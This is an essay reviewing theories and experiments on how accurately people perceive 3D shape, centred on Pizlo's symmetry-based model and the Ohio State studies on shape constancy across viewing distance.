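The eye forms a perspective image, in which parallel lines converge. Because the lines between partners are parallel in the object, their images meet at a single vanishing point when extended. In *Unifying Physics and Psychophysics on the Basis of Symmetry*, Pizlo uses this point to recover shape in two steps. The direction from the eye to the vanishing point is perpendicular to the symmetry plane, so it gives the plane's slant. Then, if the directions to two partners make angles ψ and φ with the direction of the vanishing point, and the eye is at a distance *d* from the plane, the distances of the partners from the eye are:

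*r*₁ = 2*d* sin φ / sin(φ + ψ)

*r*₂ = 2*d* sin ψ / sin(φ + ψ)

If the two front feet of a chair lie at 48.0 and 42.3 degrees from the vanishing point and the symmetry plane is two metres from the eye, the feet are 2.69 and 2.97 metres away and 40 centimetres apart. Repeating this for other symmetric pairs of points recovers a single shape for the whole chair. The method fails only when the eye lies in the symmetry plane, as when someone stands directly in front of the chair.

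Symmetry recovers the chair's shape but not its size. The distance *d* remains unknown, so the chair could still be a doll's chair close to the eye.

### Weighing the image against the assumption

Real images are noisy, and real objects are never perfectly symmetrical, so the lines between partners don't meet at exactly one point. Pizlo and de Barros therefore write the recovery of shape as the search for an object *X* with the lowest cost:

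*E*(*X*) = ‖*A*(*X*) − *Y*‖ + λ‖*P*(*X*)‖

*Y* is the image that the eye receives and *A*(*X*) is the image that the candidate object would cast, so the left-hand term is the mismatch between them. *P*(*X*) compares the two halves of the candidate and is zero if they mirror each other exactly. The number λ sets the weight of asymmetry relative to mismatch. Pizlo recommends a small λ when the image is reliable and a large one when it is noisy. In a Bayesian version of the formula, the candidate with the lowest total is the most probable object, and λ follows from the viewer's trust in the image and in the symmetry.

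This cost function cannot determine the shape from an orthographic image. Every box in the table matches the image and is perfectly symmetric, so they all have a cost of zero. The formula needs another term to choose among them, such as one that rewards compactness.

### Models that put the constraints together

Beers and Pizlo's model makes four estimates of the slant. Two come from the measures of compactness, one from a second plane of symmetry, and one from the vanishing point. The vanishing point gets more weight in larger images, where perspective is stronger. Their formula gives it a weight of about 5 per cent when the image spans 7 degrees of the visual field and about 30 per cent when it spans 20.

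The model's slants correlate with those of individual observers at 0.92 to 0.98 for natural objects and rectangular blocks. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because Beers and Pizlo fitted the weights on the other three estimates to each observer's answers, separately for each kind of object. The true slants also ranged from 15 to 75 degrees, so any method that came close to the truth would correlate highly with people who also came close. The median difference between an observer's aspect ratio and the model's was about 23 per cent. The observers' typical errors for natural objects were no larger, so the true shape predicted their answers at least as well as the model did.

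Beers (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for recovering 3D natural shapes from perspective images*, treats the constraints as prior probabilities. In a hierarchical model, the quantities that control the priors have probability distributions of their own. Beers varied the simulated distance of an object shown in a still image, and observers adjusted a rotating object to match it. As distance increases, the lines between partners become closer to parallel, and the vanishing point becomes harder to locate. The observers' percepts often became less accurate as well. The best versions of the model combine compactness, a second symmetry and perspective, and give perspective less weight when it is unreliable. If Beers is right about this, the same object can appear to have different proportions at different distances, and the visual system preserves its shape only when the perspective information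 is good.

A viewer has to work out which points in an image are partners, a hard step that both models skip. Beers and Pizlo gave their model these matches, along with the positions of points hidden at the back of the object. They describe finding the matches as the remaining challenge.

Hii (2025), in *Bilaterally Symmetric 3D Reconstructor (BiS3D)*, presents the first fully autonomous model of this kind, which needs no such help. It works from a single orthographic image:

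1. It finds pairs of similar contours in the image.
2. It treats each pair as mirror images and gives them depth.
3. It extends these depths to the other visible edges by assuming that faces are flat. Once three corners of a face have depths, the fourth corner must lie where its line of sight meets the same plane.
4. It reflects one half of the object to fill in the hidden back.
5. It sets the aspect ratio by maximising compactness.

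Hii tested people and the model on whether two images showed the same polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. The performance of both depended on how much the slant differed between the images. The carton shows why this can happen. When its symmetry plane is at 45 degrees, its most compact interpretation is 1.18 times as long as it is wide, but at 70 degrees the ratio is about 0.97. A viewer who relied on compactness could therefore mistake two views of the same carton for views of different boxes.

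### Pizlo's argument and the three claims

In *Philosophizing cannot substitute for experimentation* (2015), Pizlo argued that shape must be exempt from Hoffman's interface theory because symmetry makes the recovery of shape veridical. He added that people have adapted successfully to the natural environment because they see shapes and scenes accurately. By 2026, Pizlo and colleagues instead based their case on the example of a chair, whose shape is conserved in the percept while its wood and weight are missing. They were also more cautious, writing that the three-dimensional representation is "often veridical or nearly so".

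The geometry supports the claim that people see shape accurately, provided certain conditions hold. The recovered shape is correct if the object is symmetrical, the viewer correctly matches its symmetrical points, and perspective or another constraint that is true of the object fixes the aspect ratio. Everyone in this debate can accept that, but experiments have to determine whether human vision meets the conditions.

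The geometry doesn't show that shape is the only property people see accurately. Neither do the missing wood and weight, since a viewer can still see that the chair is wooden. Pizlo would have to show that no comparable constraint recovers anything else. But Pizlo and de Barros write that every inverse problem in vision uses a cost function like theirs, with different data and constraints. One example they mention is the oldest model of lightness, which uses the ratio of light from two surfaces. If chalk reflects 18 times as much light as coal, it sends the eye 18 times as much under any lamp that lights them equally. This ratio fixes how light the surfaces are relative to each other but not how light each one is, just as an image fixes a chair's proportions but not its size. Pizlo and de Barros say that this simple model fails in natural scenes, partly because it ignores the three-dimensional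 shapes of objects. That puts shape before lightness in the order of calculation, but people could still see lightness accurately.

Pizlo's equations also count against the claim that shape is enough. Each object in a room has its own unknown distance *d*, so even someone who sees every shape perfectly can't tell how large the chair is compared with the table. Pizlo uses the floor the objects share to replace these unknowns with a single one, the viewer's eye height.

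The shape of objects can help the viewer use the floor. The symmetry plane of an upright chair is vertical, so the lines joining its mirror-image points are horizontal and their vanishing point lies on the horizon. Two chairs that face different ways give two vanishing points, and the line through them is the horizon. The viewer can then work out from the image which directions are level, which would be impossible with shapeless lumps. The viewer still needs the floor and their own eye height to get sizes and distances in metres.

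### Making a private percept public

Pizlo uses reports of symmetry to answer the objection that nobody can compare a private percept with an object. An observer who reports a quadrilateral with four axes of mirror symmetry must see a square, whatever they have learned to call it. Experimenters can't learn the proportions of a carton or a chair from such reports, so they still need a matching task, such as Beers and Pizlo's, in which observers adjust a rotating object.

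Reports of symmetry are also compatible with Hoffman's view. In the 2015 comment, Pizlo objects that Hoffman and colleagues could keep their theory only by claiming that people's actions are symmetrical, not their percepts, which he regards as a return to behaviourism. But a report is itself an action, and it shows that the observer's percepts are organised in a way that supports correct answers about symmetry. Further argument is needed to show that those percepts resemble the object.

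### The analogy with Noether's theorem

Pizlo and de Barros try to deepen the case by comparing it with a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. Physicists describe the motion of a system by its action, which they get by adding up over time the Lagrangian *L*, usually kinetic energy minus potential energy. On the path that the system really follows, slight changes to the path make no difference to the action. For a particle moving along a line, this condition gives:

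d/d*t* (∂*L*/∂*ẋ*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *x* is its position and *ẋ* its velocity. If every place on the line is alike, *L* does not depend on *x*, so the right-hand side is zero. The quantity ∂*L*/∂*ẋ*, which is mass times velocity, therefore never changes. This is the conservation of momentum, and Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of the action yields a conserved quantity in the same way.

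In the analogy, the cost *E* corresponds to the action, and a path through time corresponds to a curve in the symmetry plane through the midpoints of the object's matching pairs. *E* is the same for a symmetrical object and its mirror image, and Pizlo and de Barros suggest that this symmetry also implies a conserved quantity, perceived shape.

Noether's theorem doesn't prove this. As Pizlo and de Barros acknowledge, the theorem concerns continuous shifts, whereas mirror reflection is discrete. The derivation depends on how *L* changes when *x* changes slightly, and an object can't be slightly reflected. A mirror-symmetrical cost doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. An object and its mirror image have the same volume and surface area, so a cost that rewards compactness stays the same under reflection, yet using it turns the carton into a nearly square box. The theorems of projective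 geometry, together with constraints that are true of the object, make the recovery accurate. Pizlo and de Barros use those theorems to explain why the lowest cost belongs to the correct shape.

Conservation also means something different in the two cases. Momentum has the same value before and after a collision, and a physicist can measure it with the same instruments both times. Saying that a percept conserves a chair's shape means that the percept matches the chair, which is the claim under dispute.

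The analogy is still a useful guide to experiments. If constancy means that something stays the same under a group of transformations, an experimenter should apply the whole group, but Pizlo and de Barros point out that studies of size constancy have nearly always changed an object's distance and almost never rotated it. Pizlo and colleagues also note a limit of the comparison. A soap film can pull a loop of thread into a perfect circle through forces between neighbouring molecules, but it will never make a butterfly, because matching the two wings requires comparing points that are far apart.

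### When the assumption is false

The cost function correctly predicts the mistake viewers make with the Ames chair, which is to see a chair where there are really six unconnected parts. Both the chair and the true scene match the image, but the chair is symmetrical and has zero cost, while the true scene is asymmetrical and has a higher cost, so anyone who minimises the cost will see a chair. The same rule gets real chairs right, and how often it succeeds depends on how often things that cast symmetrical-looking images really are symmetrical.

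Smaller errors should be more common. If the image contains no noise, the true object has no mismatch, so its whole cost comes from its asymmetry. The winning candidate's cost is no higher, so it can't be more asymmetrical than the true object. If people use this rule, slightly lopsided things should look at least as symmetrical as they are. Pizlo says that people see a chair with a broken leg as a symmetrical object with one broken part, and asks what could be more veridical. That is reasonable for a snapped leg. The difficult cases are a face with one eye slightly higher than the other, or a chair with one arm a centimetre too long, where the theory predicts a bias that the viewer might never notice.

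A visual system can have trouble detecting that its assumption of symmetry is false. For separate points, symmetry is a strict requirement, because the lines joining each point to its partner must all meet at one vanishing point. Smooth curves have no marked points to match, so the viewer can choose which points correspond. Pizlo and de Barros take their recovery formulas from a 2011 paper by Sawada, Li and Pizlo, *Any pair of 2D curves is consistent with a 3D symmetric interpretation*. If almost any two curves can be interpreted as symmetric, a visual system needs other evidence, such as the flatness of faces, before it treats them as two halves of one object.

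Pizlo and de Barros hold that people can't perceive the shapes of objects with no symmetry, even when two eyes or shading reveal that the objects are solid. Such shapes can still be recovered mathematically, since Pizlo notes that three orthographic views or two perspective views of a rotating rigid object are enough to determine its shape, and this applies even to a bent wire. He counts this as symmetry too, because the views repeat information about one unchanging object, and he treats the two eyes' views in the same way. Nearly all shape recovery relies on symmetry in this broad sense, which covers any useful redundancy, but the claim that people need mirror symmetry in the object itself is much stronger.

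### From a recoverable shape to the shape people see

Even when an object is perfectly symmetrical, viewers may not see the shape that geometry allows them to recover. Pizlo (2023), in *Theories in 3D visual perception*, argues that the two should match because there are few ways to get a three-dimensional interpretation from a single image. But compactness and a second symmetry plane can each be used to complete the same image, and they give different shapes for the carton. Neural networks without built-in symmetry now match human accuracy in judging three-dimensional shape. Petrov, Yu and Todd (2022), in *Are Mirror-Symmetric Objects of Special Importance for 3D Shape Perception?*, point to failures of shape constancy when people use both eyes to view bilaterally symmetrical objects at different distances.

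In the paper on physics and psychophysics, Pizlo argues from action instead. Someone who switches on a coffee-maker to drink coffee five minutes later must be able to predict what will happen, and good predictions need a good model of the surroundings. He concludes that veridical representations must exist. The argument is somewhat convincing, but it applies to more than shape. Someone reaching for a cup needs to know its size and distance, which its shape doesn't determine, at least as much as its proportions. Actions can also succeed despite errors in perception, so their success can't show that a percept is exact.

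### Coordinates and the comparison of shapes

Todd and Petrov raise a different objection, which would stand even if the recovery were perfect. The algorithm in Pizlo's model produces a list of the three-dimensional coordinates of the object's corners and a record of which corners are connected. For smoothly curved surfaces, they say, the output amounts to a depth map. People don't describe shapes by listing coordinates, and all the numbers change when the object moves. The list does not explain how people recognise the same shape at different sizes, divide an object into parts, or notice some changes more readily than others.

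A list of coordinates contains all of an object's angles and proportions, and there are efficient methods for shifting, turning and resizing one set of points to fit another. A visual system with the coordinates could therefore compare two chairs. But people don't compare shapes the way these methods do. In an experiment that Todd and Petrov describe, people's thresholds for detecting a change in proportions were 10 to 30 times as large as their thresholds for detecting a hole. A theory that explains only how coordinates are recovered doesn't account for this difference.

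Hii's model outputs contours, surfaces and a volume, not only a list of corners. Hii compares two reconstructed shapes by dividing the volume they share by the volume they fill together, but an example from Todd and Petrov counts against this measure. Dragging one corner of a square sideways changes less of its area than shifting a whole edge outwards, so the overlap measure rates it as the smaller change. People notice the corner change more easily, because the square's sides are no longer parallel.

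## Experiments on how accurately people see shape

It is geometrically possible to recover the shape of a symmetrical object from its image, but experimenters have to measure percepts to find out whether people do. Pizlo's group reports that people see symmetrical objects almost exactly as they are, while James Todd, Alexander Petrov and Ying Yu, at Ohio State University, report that such objects seem to flatten as they move away. Both groups tested polyhedra with one plane of symmetry, which means much of the disagreement comes from the tasks they set.

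### Recognising a shape from a new direction

Pizlo and de Barros describe an experiment in which three observers saw pairs of objects from different directions and judged whether the two had the same shape. The experiment used six types of object. The measure of performance was *d*′, which shows how well an observer tells "same" pairs from "different" ones after allowing for a preference for either answer. A *d*′ of zero means guessing. With symmetrical polyhedra, the observers did reliably better than guessing, whether they used one eye or two. If people got depth only by comparing the images in their two eyes, the observers should have guessed with one eye closed and done equally well on all six types with both eyes open.

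Pizlo's group contrasts these objects with bent lines that have no symmetry, but a bent line differs from a solid in other ways too. Lee and Saunders made a fairer comparison in *Symmetry Facilitates Shape Constancy for Smoothly Curved 3D Objects*. They generated smooth, pebble-like objects and an equally bumpy symmetrical version of each. Sixteen observers saw one object for two seconds and then another, turned by up to 60 degrees and lit from a different direction. They judged symmetrical objects more accurately, whether they could use shading, binocular vision or both. In a second experiment, the amount of turning stayed the same throughout a block of trials, which helped mainly with the asymmetrical objects. Part of the advantage of symmetry is therefore that it shows which way an object is facing, but the symmetrical objects kept some of their advantage even then.

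Symmetry clearly helps people recognise a shape, but recognition tests don't show that they see it accurately, because someone who saw every chair as a fifth too tall would still pass. Lee and Saunders also point out that a single image of a symmetrical object is consistent with so few shapes that a viewer can often rule out a different object without working out the exact shape.

### Matching a rotating object

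An experimenter can measure perceived proportions by asking an observer to adjust one object until it looks the same shape as another. Li, Sawada, Shi, Kwon and Pizlo did this in *A Bayesian model of binocular perception of 3D mirror symmetrical polyhedra* (2011). Each of their four observers saw a still polyhedron, the reference, beside a second one that rotated continuously. The observer could change the rotating one only into other symmetrical objects that would cast the same orthographic image as the reference, so only its aspect ratio could be adjusted.

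Pizlo's group measures the error as

log₂(tan σ / tan σᵣ)

where σ is the true slant of the symmetry plane and σᵣ is the slant that goes with the shape the observer chose. The observer never reports a slant, and the experimenters calculate it from the chosen shape. Suppose the true slant is 45 degrees and the observer's choice corresponds to 40. The tangents are 1 and 0.839, their ratio is 1.19, and the logarithm is about 0.25, which means a 19 per cent error in the aspect ratio. For the 1:1:2 carton, this observer would have chosen a box 11.0 centimetres wide and 18.5 long. Its width is 19 per cent too great relative to its length, and its length is 1.68 times its width instead of twice. A perfect match scores zero, and errors of +1 and −1 mean that the aspect ratio is double or half what it should be.

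A five-degree error in slant matters more when the true slant is far from 45 degrees. If the true slant is 15 degrees and the observer's choice corresponds to 10, the shape error is 0.60, or 52 per cent. The formula gives the same size of error for 75 degrees seen as 80, but Li and colleagues found larger errors at small slants than at large ones. At a small slant, the viewer sees the object nearly side-on, so its width extends mostly in depth. In *Computational models of three-dimensional shape perception*, a doctoral dissertation that Pizlo supervised, observers came close to the true shape at slants between 30 and 60 degrees with one eye, and over almost the whole range with both.

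Beers and Pizlo extended the method to everyday objects. Three observers, one of them an author, viewed a large monitor with one eye in a dark room, their heads in a rest about half a metre from the screen. The everyday objects were computer models of things such as cars, aeroplanes, chairs and beds. For comparison, the experimenters made polyhedra by joining two boxes, which were either rectangular or irregular with no right angles. They showed all three kinds of object in both orthographic and perspective images, which made six conditions of 100 trials each, and no object appeared twice. Observers pressed two keys to change the aspect ratio of the rotating object.

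For natural objects, the median error ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across observers and types of image, or 11 to 23 per cent in aspect ratio. Observers did about as well with rectangular polyhedra and much worse with irregular ones. Perspective images helped slightly. The slants implied by different observers' choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 for natural and rectangular objects, but only at 0.75 to 0.82 for irregular ones.

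Beers and Pizlo call performance with natural objects almost perfect, which is generous. The median error was 23 per cent, so half the errors were larger than that, and a chair 23 per cent too deep for its width would look odd. Still, observers using one eye had few of the usual clues to depth, and they rarely misjudged the shape badly.

### The same object at different distances

Other laboratories had long found larger and more regular errors. In 1991, Elizabeth Johnston asked people to look with both eyes at a cylinder and judge whether its cross-section was stretched or squashed in depth compared with a circle. Their judgments were nearly right when the cylinder was about one metre away, but cylinders looked too deep at half a metre and too flat at two metres.

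The geometry of seeing with two eyes explains the direction of these errors. If the eyes are a distance *I* apart, an object of depth *d* at distance *D* produces a disparity, or difference between the two images, of about *Id*/*D*². Its width *w* fills an angle of about *w*/*D*. The viewer needs to know *D* to work out the object's shape from these measurements. A viewer who takes the distance to be *D*₀ will misjudge the width by a factor of *D*₀/*D* and the depth by the square of that factor, so the ratio of depth to width will be wrong by a factor of *D*₀/*D*. Someone who treated everything as one metre away would see a cylinder at half a metre as twice as deep relative to its width as it really is, and one at two metres as half as deep.

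Pizlo and colleagues objected in 2010 that such experiments used objects too simple, or too awkwardly placed, for symmetry to help. To use symmetry, a viewer needs to see at least four pairs of matching points, and the symmetry plane must not lie along the line of sight. The objection is partly justified, since Johnston's cylinders had no corners to match.

Yu, Todd and Petrov (2021), in *Failures of stereoscopic shape constancy over changes of viewing distance and size*, therefore repeated the test with objects that met these conditions. They used ten symmetrical polyhedra, each with 16 corners, and set the symmetry plane at 45 degrees, the most favourable angle. Special glasses gave each eye its own image. Twelve observers viewed an object at a simulated distance of 1.5 metres and stretched or squashed it in depth until it matched a reference object at 0.7, 1.5 or 2.3 metres. Neither object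 rotated. Distance significantly affected ten observers. At 2.3 metres, the apparent squashing ranged from none to 65 per cent across observers.

In *Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments*, Yu and colleagues added asymmetrical objects, made by moving each corner of the symmetrical ones in a random direction by about a tenth of the object's extent. If people used symmetry to correct for distance, they should have done better with the symmetrical objects. Distance affected all 13 observers and accounted for 63 per cent of the variation within observers. Symmetry, alone and in combination with distance, accounted for less than 1 per cent. The data were about 200 times as probable if symmetry had no effect as if it had a medium-sized effect that also changed with distance. This figure fell to 18 against a model with only small effects, so the experiment is weaker evidence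 against a slight benefit.

A viewer who made no allowance for distance would see an object's ratio of depth to width shrink by a factor of 3.3 when the object moved from 0.7 to 2.3 metres away. Three observers, two of them authors, saw it shrink by a factor of about 1.5. For three others the factor was above 3, so they made little or no allowance for distance.

Both studies used a screen fixed 1.5 metres away, which may have exaggerated the effect. Yu and colleagues reply that a flat screen should make near objects look too flat, the opposite of what they found. But the screen also kept the observers' eyes focused at 1.5 metres. If that pulled their sense of distance towards 1.5 metres, near objects would look too deep and far ones too flat, as reported. Guan and Banks (2016), in *Stereoscopic depth constancy*, gave observers correct focus along with the other signals of distance, and found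 that the depth of a surface's bumps looked nearly the same from different distances.

But focus cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears with real objects. In a 2003 study by Todd and Norman, nine out of ten observers judged cardboard pyramids to be more squashed when they were farther away. *A Two-Tiered Model of the Perception of Aspect Ratio* (Rubner and Singh, 2024) cites a finding by Hibbard and colleagues that people underestimate the aspect ratio of surfaces seen with both eyes by about 13 per cent, whereas standard Bayesian models predict accurate judgements.

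Linton thinks shape perception is even less constant than these experiments suggest. In *Minimal theory of 3D vision*, he argues that stereo vision doesn't correct for distance, so things look flatter as they get farther away, and people correct for this by reasoning. Someone who knows that a sphere is five metres away, and that distant things look flat, will deliberately set it flatter than one at a metre. Linton compares this to drawing parallel railway tracks as converging lines, which doesn't mean seeing the drawn lines as parallel. His view would explain why observers differ so much, since some might reason more than others. But it is hard to test, because an adjustment looks the same whether it comes from seeing or from reasoning.

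### Succeeding without looking at the reference object

Yu and colleagues attribute the good results of Pizlo's group to the rotating comparison object. An object that turns through a full circle reveals its shape far better than a still one does. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the correct setting was also always the most compact one, so an observer could find it by ignoring the reference object and adjusting the rotating one until it looked as compact as possible.

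To test this, Yu and colleagues showed three observers only the turning object and told them to make it as compact as they could. These observers never saw the reference object, yet their settings were closer to its shape than those of Li's observers, who could see it. The control shows that people can do the task without seeing the reference object, but not that Li's observers did it without using the reference object.

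Two features of Li's results suggest that the observers didn't ignore the reference object, or not entirely. They were less accurate than the control observers, who saw the same turning object without the reference object. Their accuracy also depended on whether they viewed the reference object with one eye or two, although they always viewed the turning object with one eye. The second eye could not have helped them if they had ignored the reference object.

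Compactness is not much of a shortcut for Beers and Pizlo's natural objects, because it gives the wrong proportions for things as long as the carton. But observers could adjust a turning car until its wheels looked round, or a turning bed until its mattress had square corners, and so find the right answer without ever looking at the still image. With rectangular polyhedra, they could look for right angles. Irregular polyhedra offer neither shortcut, and observers did worst with them.

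Pizlo's theory predicts the same pattern. If the visual system uses a second plane of symmetry to interpret a still image, it will do well with cars and beds and badly with irregular polyhedra. Comparing types of object cannot separate the two explanations, because the regularities that would help people see the reference object correctly would also let them do the task without it. Beers and Pizlo turned the comparison object about a different axis and made it a fifth smaller to prevent observers from matching flat outlines, but observers could still look for round wheels instead of using the reference object.

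Pizlo's group has kept the method, and Beers and Pizlo (2024) again used a turning object in *The role of uncertain perspective information in recovering 3D symmetrical shapes*. In the later work by Beers, observers often became less accurate when the still object was farther away. This is some evidence that they were looking at it, because its distance would not have affected people who ignored it, unless the turning object's distance changed too. Pizlo and colleagues (2026) repeat that people see mirror-symmetrical shapes much more accurately than asymmetrical shapes revealed by motion, which is a different comparison from the one Yu and colleagues made.

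### Errors the observers could not report

Li and colleagues' method had a second limitation. Observers could choose only symmetrical objects, and none of these was a version of the reference object squashed in depth, so an observer who saw the reference object as squashed had no way to report it.

Anna, who sees everything compressed in depth by 15 per cent, sees the carton as skewed when it stands at 45 degrees. Its length and width both run diagonally away from her, so they shrink equally, and the carton still looks twice as long as it is wide. The objects she may choose from include no skewed boxes. If she matches the ratio of length to width, she picks the true carton and scores an error of zero, even though she sees it as skewed.

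Pizlo's group justified this restriction in Jayadevan, Sawada and colleagues (2018), *Perception of 3D Symmetrical and Nearly Symmetrical Shapes*, on the grounds that no observer had ever reported seeing a symmetrical object as asymmetrical. This does little to address the problem, because Yu and colleagues found that people are poor at telling whether a still object is symmetrical. They show a polyhedron beside a copy stretched by 20 per cent in depth, and it is hard to tell which is symmetrical.

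The 2018 study removed the restriction by letting observers produce every squashed or skewed version of the reference object. Three observers, two of them authors, wore a virtual-reality headset and used a joystick to adjust three numbers that controlled how much the rotating object was stretched in depth and sheared in two directions. The experimenters showed 90 objects, 30 symmetrical and 60 not, at a distance of one metre, then again at a simulated distance of one kilometre and a thousand times the size. At a kilometre, the two eyes receive practically the same image.

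In the nearer condition, observers called 80 to 95 per cent of the symmetrical objects symmetrical. Most of the shapes they then produced for these objects were nearly symmetrical, with corresponding angles in the two halves differing by no more than nine degrees on average. When Jayadevan and colleagues plotted the corner depths from one observer's settings against the true depths, they saw no systematic distortion. Two of the three observers also called many of the asymmetrical objects symmetrical. Their choices were biased towards symmetry and compactness, as Pizlo's cost function predicts for slightly asymmetrical objects.

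Yu and colleagues object to the claim of no distortion for three reasons. First, Jayadevan and colleagues reported no statistical test of it. Second, they measured error as the average difference between corresponding angles. When Yu and colleagues applied this measure to their own data, it gave errors of about the same size and did not show the large effect that distance had. Third, the reference object and the turning object were both one metre away. If everything at that distance looked equally squashed, the observer would still match them perfectly. One metre is also the distance at which Johnston's observers were nearly right.

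The Ohio experiments have a weakness too. Their two objects faced the same way, and stretching an object in depth hardly changes its image from that direction. The settings differed almost entirely in the disparity between the eyes, so the task encouraged observers to rely on disparity alone.

Even so, all the observers said they could clearly see the adjustable object stretch and shrink, which is awkward for Pizlo's theory. In the models of Li and Jayadevan, the two eyes contribute mainly depth order, meaning which of two points is nearer, and symmetry and compactness determine the rest. Stretching an object in depth doesn't change the depth order, so on these models the object should have looked much the same at every setting.

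### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would use real objects, or displays that give correct focus, at distances from half a metre to several metres. The comparison object would stay still at a fixed distance and face a different way from the reference object, and observers could change both its proportions and its depth. The objects would be symmetrical but have unfamiliar proportions, such as chairs with randomly chosen seat depths, so that observers could not answer from their knowledge of chairs. On some trials the experimenters would hide the reference object. If observers did just as well on those trials, the results would not be evidence of how they saw it.

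The carton example shows which measurements would distinguish the theories. The table gives the ratios of length to width that a viewer would see from far away and at the carton's level. The carton's long side runs either mostly across the view (a slant of 20 degrees) or mostly away from the viewer (70 degrees).

| What the viewer does | Long side mostly across the view | Long side mostly in depth |
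|---|---|---|
| Sees the shape accurately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compresses depth by 15 per cent | 2.26 | 1.77 |
| Chooses the most compact symmetrical box | about 1.4 | 0.97 |

When the long side runs mostly in depth, compression of depth and a preference for compactness both make the carton look too short, so an experimenter could confuse them. When the long side runs mostly across the view, compression makes the carton look too long, while a preference for compactness makes it look much too short. Pizlo's theory allows the compactness error when perspective is weak, and Yu and colleagues predict compression that grows with distance. If observers answered near 2 in both positions at every distance, that would be strong evidence that people see metric shape accurately.

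### Which changes people notice

Small errors of proportion may go unnoticed, because people are least sensitive to that aspect of shape. The thresholds for holes and proportions that Todd and Petrov compare come from an experiment in which observers tried to detect four kinds of change to a flat figure: a hole punched through it, a curve added to a straight edge, parallel edges made to converge, or a change in its overall proportions. The experimenters varied the size of each change to find the smallest that observers detected three-quarters of the time. To compare the four kinds of change, they measured size on nine different scales. On every scale, observers detected holes most easily, then curvature, then the loss of parallelism, and changes in proportion least easily.

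This is the order of Klein's geometries, from topology down to metric shape. The psychologist Lin Chen had proposed about 40 years earlier that people see a change more easily when it disturbs a more basic geometry. The order also holds for objects in depth. In another experiment, observers compared wire figures made of four straight segments, and the experimenters altered a figure by rotating one segment by 40 degrees. When the rotation changed which segments met, observers were almost always right and took about one second. When it changed only whether three of the segments lay in one plane, an affine property, they were right 90 per cent of the time and took two seconds. When it changed only angles and proportions, they were right 80 per cent of the time and took three seconds.

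These results favour the idea that people perceive affine shape well and metric shape roughly. That is enough for many purposes. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* (Linton, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports that computer scientists in the 1990s found they could program navigation and object recognition with affine geometry, and that some thought their field had tried too hard to measure exact distances.

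But people who are poor at noticing changes in proportions may still see proportions. People in the wire-figure experiment detected a change that affine geometry ignores four times out of five. The flat figures had no hidden depth to recover, so the difficulty there was in comparing proportions, not in working them out from an image. Low sensitivity would make people's matches vary from trial to trial, but it would not make distant objects look consistently flatter than near ones. It does help explain how someone could make such an error and never notice it.

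### The tilted coin

Matching experiments rely on the assumption that a person looking at an object sees one shape. Philosophers have long wondered whether this is true of a coin tilted away from the viewer. The coin looks round, but it also seems elliptical in some way.

*Sustained representation of perspectival shape* (Morales, Bax and Firestone, 2020) reports nine experiments in which observers saw a circle and an ellipse and had to pick out the real ellipse as fast as possible. In every experiment, including those with moving displays and real objects, observers took longer when the circle was tilted so that its outline matched the ellipse's than when both shapes faced them. They still chose correctly more than 94 per cent of the time overall. Morales and colleagues concluded that the tilted circle's elliptical outline remains part of what observers perceive, alongside its true shape,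 and slows their choice.

Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived*, reply that the experiments could not show this. When the outlines match, observers have to tell the objects apart by shading, highlights or the visible edge of the coin, which are weaker cues than outline. Weaker cues slow people down whether or not an ellipse is interfering. Burge and Burge add that no version of the design could avoid this problem, because removing all the other cues would make the two objects look identical.

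They also found a difference in accuracy that the original paper had left out. In the first experiment, observers were right 98.5 per cent of the time in the easy condition and 94.6 per cent in the hard one, and accuracy fell in all nine experiments. The experiments that slowed observers most also tended to reduce their accuracy most, with a correlation of 0.91. Morales and colleagues had taken the high overall accuracy as a sign that nobody was confused about the true shapes.

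Morales and colleagues ran another experiment in 2021 to answer a separate criticism by Linton. In *Empirical evidence for perspectival similarity* (2023), Morales and Firestone replied to Burge and Burge that their claim was more modest than their critics supposed. They hold that a tilted coin resembles an ellipse in some respect, not that people perceive an extra object between the coin and its image. This removes much of the philosophical disagreement. The objection about weaker cues remains the best reason to doubt the experiments, since a difficult choice takes longer for many reasons.

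Both sides accept that people see the coin as round, but the task is too coarse to show how accurately they see its shape. A coin tilted by 45 degrees has an outline 71 per cent as wide as it is high. An observer who saw the coin as 85 per cent as wide as it is high could still tell it from an ellipse with a width 71 per cent of its height.

### Fragments of shape

If a person does not form one complete shape for each object, different tasks may draw on different pieces of information, as Hertzmann (2025) argues they do in *Lossy processing principles in 2D and 3D vision*. Many researchers think that away from the centre of gaze, the visual system keeps only a statistical summary of the image. Hertzmann proposes that it treats depth in a similar way, discarding whatever is redundant or unnecessary in a world that normally behaves consistently. People do not notice the loss until something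 violates that consistency. In change blindness, for example, they miss a large change to a scene because they never stored the detail that changed.

The idea has a precedent in robotics. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots that kept no complete model of their surroundings, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". A robot or person that can look again does not need to remember everything. Hertzmann's article is a short commentary with no new measurements, but his account makes an odd result in Todd and Norman's study easier to understand.

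Todd and Norman showed people a surface folded like an open book and asked them to adjust the fold, sometimes until its depth looked equal to its height and sometimes until its angle looked like 90 degrees. In a symmetrical fold, the ratio of depth to height determines the angle. If the depth equals the height, the angle is 53 degrees, and if the angle is 90 degrees, the depth is half the height. An observer who saw one definite shape should therefore have made the same error in both tasks. Instead, judgments of depth against height showed large compression as the distance grew, while judgments of the angle did not.

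People judged that fold's angle consistently but its proportions inconsistently, so there is no single answer to whether they saw its shape accurately. Pizlo could reply that a fold has too few corners for symmetry to determine its shape. Experimenters could address this objection by asking observers to judge the angles and proportions of symmetrical polyhedra. If those judgments agreed with each other at every distance, they would count against Hertzmann's account, even if they were wrong.

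## Evidence on experience, learned cues and properties other than shape

The adults in the shape experiments had spent decades looking at solid objects, so their results can't show whether they were born with an assumption such as symmetry or learned it. Pizlo believes that the visual system has such assumptions built in, and he treats this as part of the case that people see shapes accurately. But the origin of a percept doesn't settle whether it is accurate, since innate and learned assumptions both produce accurate percepts in some cases and inaccurate ones in others.

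| | Matches the world | Misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Built in** | Newly hatched chicks recognise by sight a texture they have only touched | Chickens raised in cages lit from below still treat light as coming from above |
| **Learned** | Newly sighted children learn which seen shape goes with a felt one | People who know bananas are yellow see a grey one as slightly yellow |

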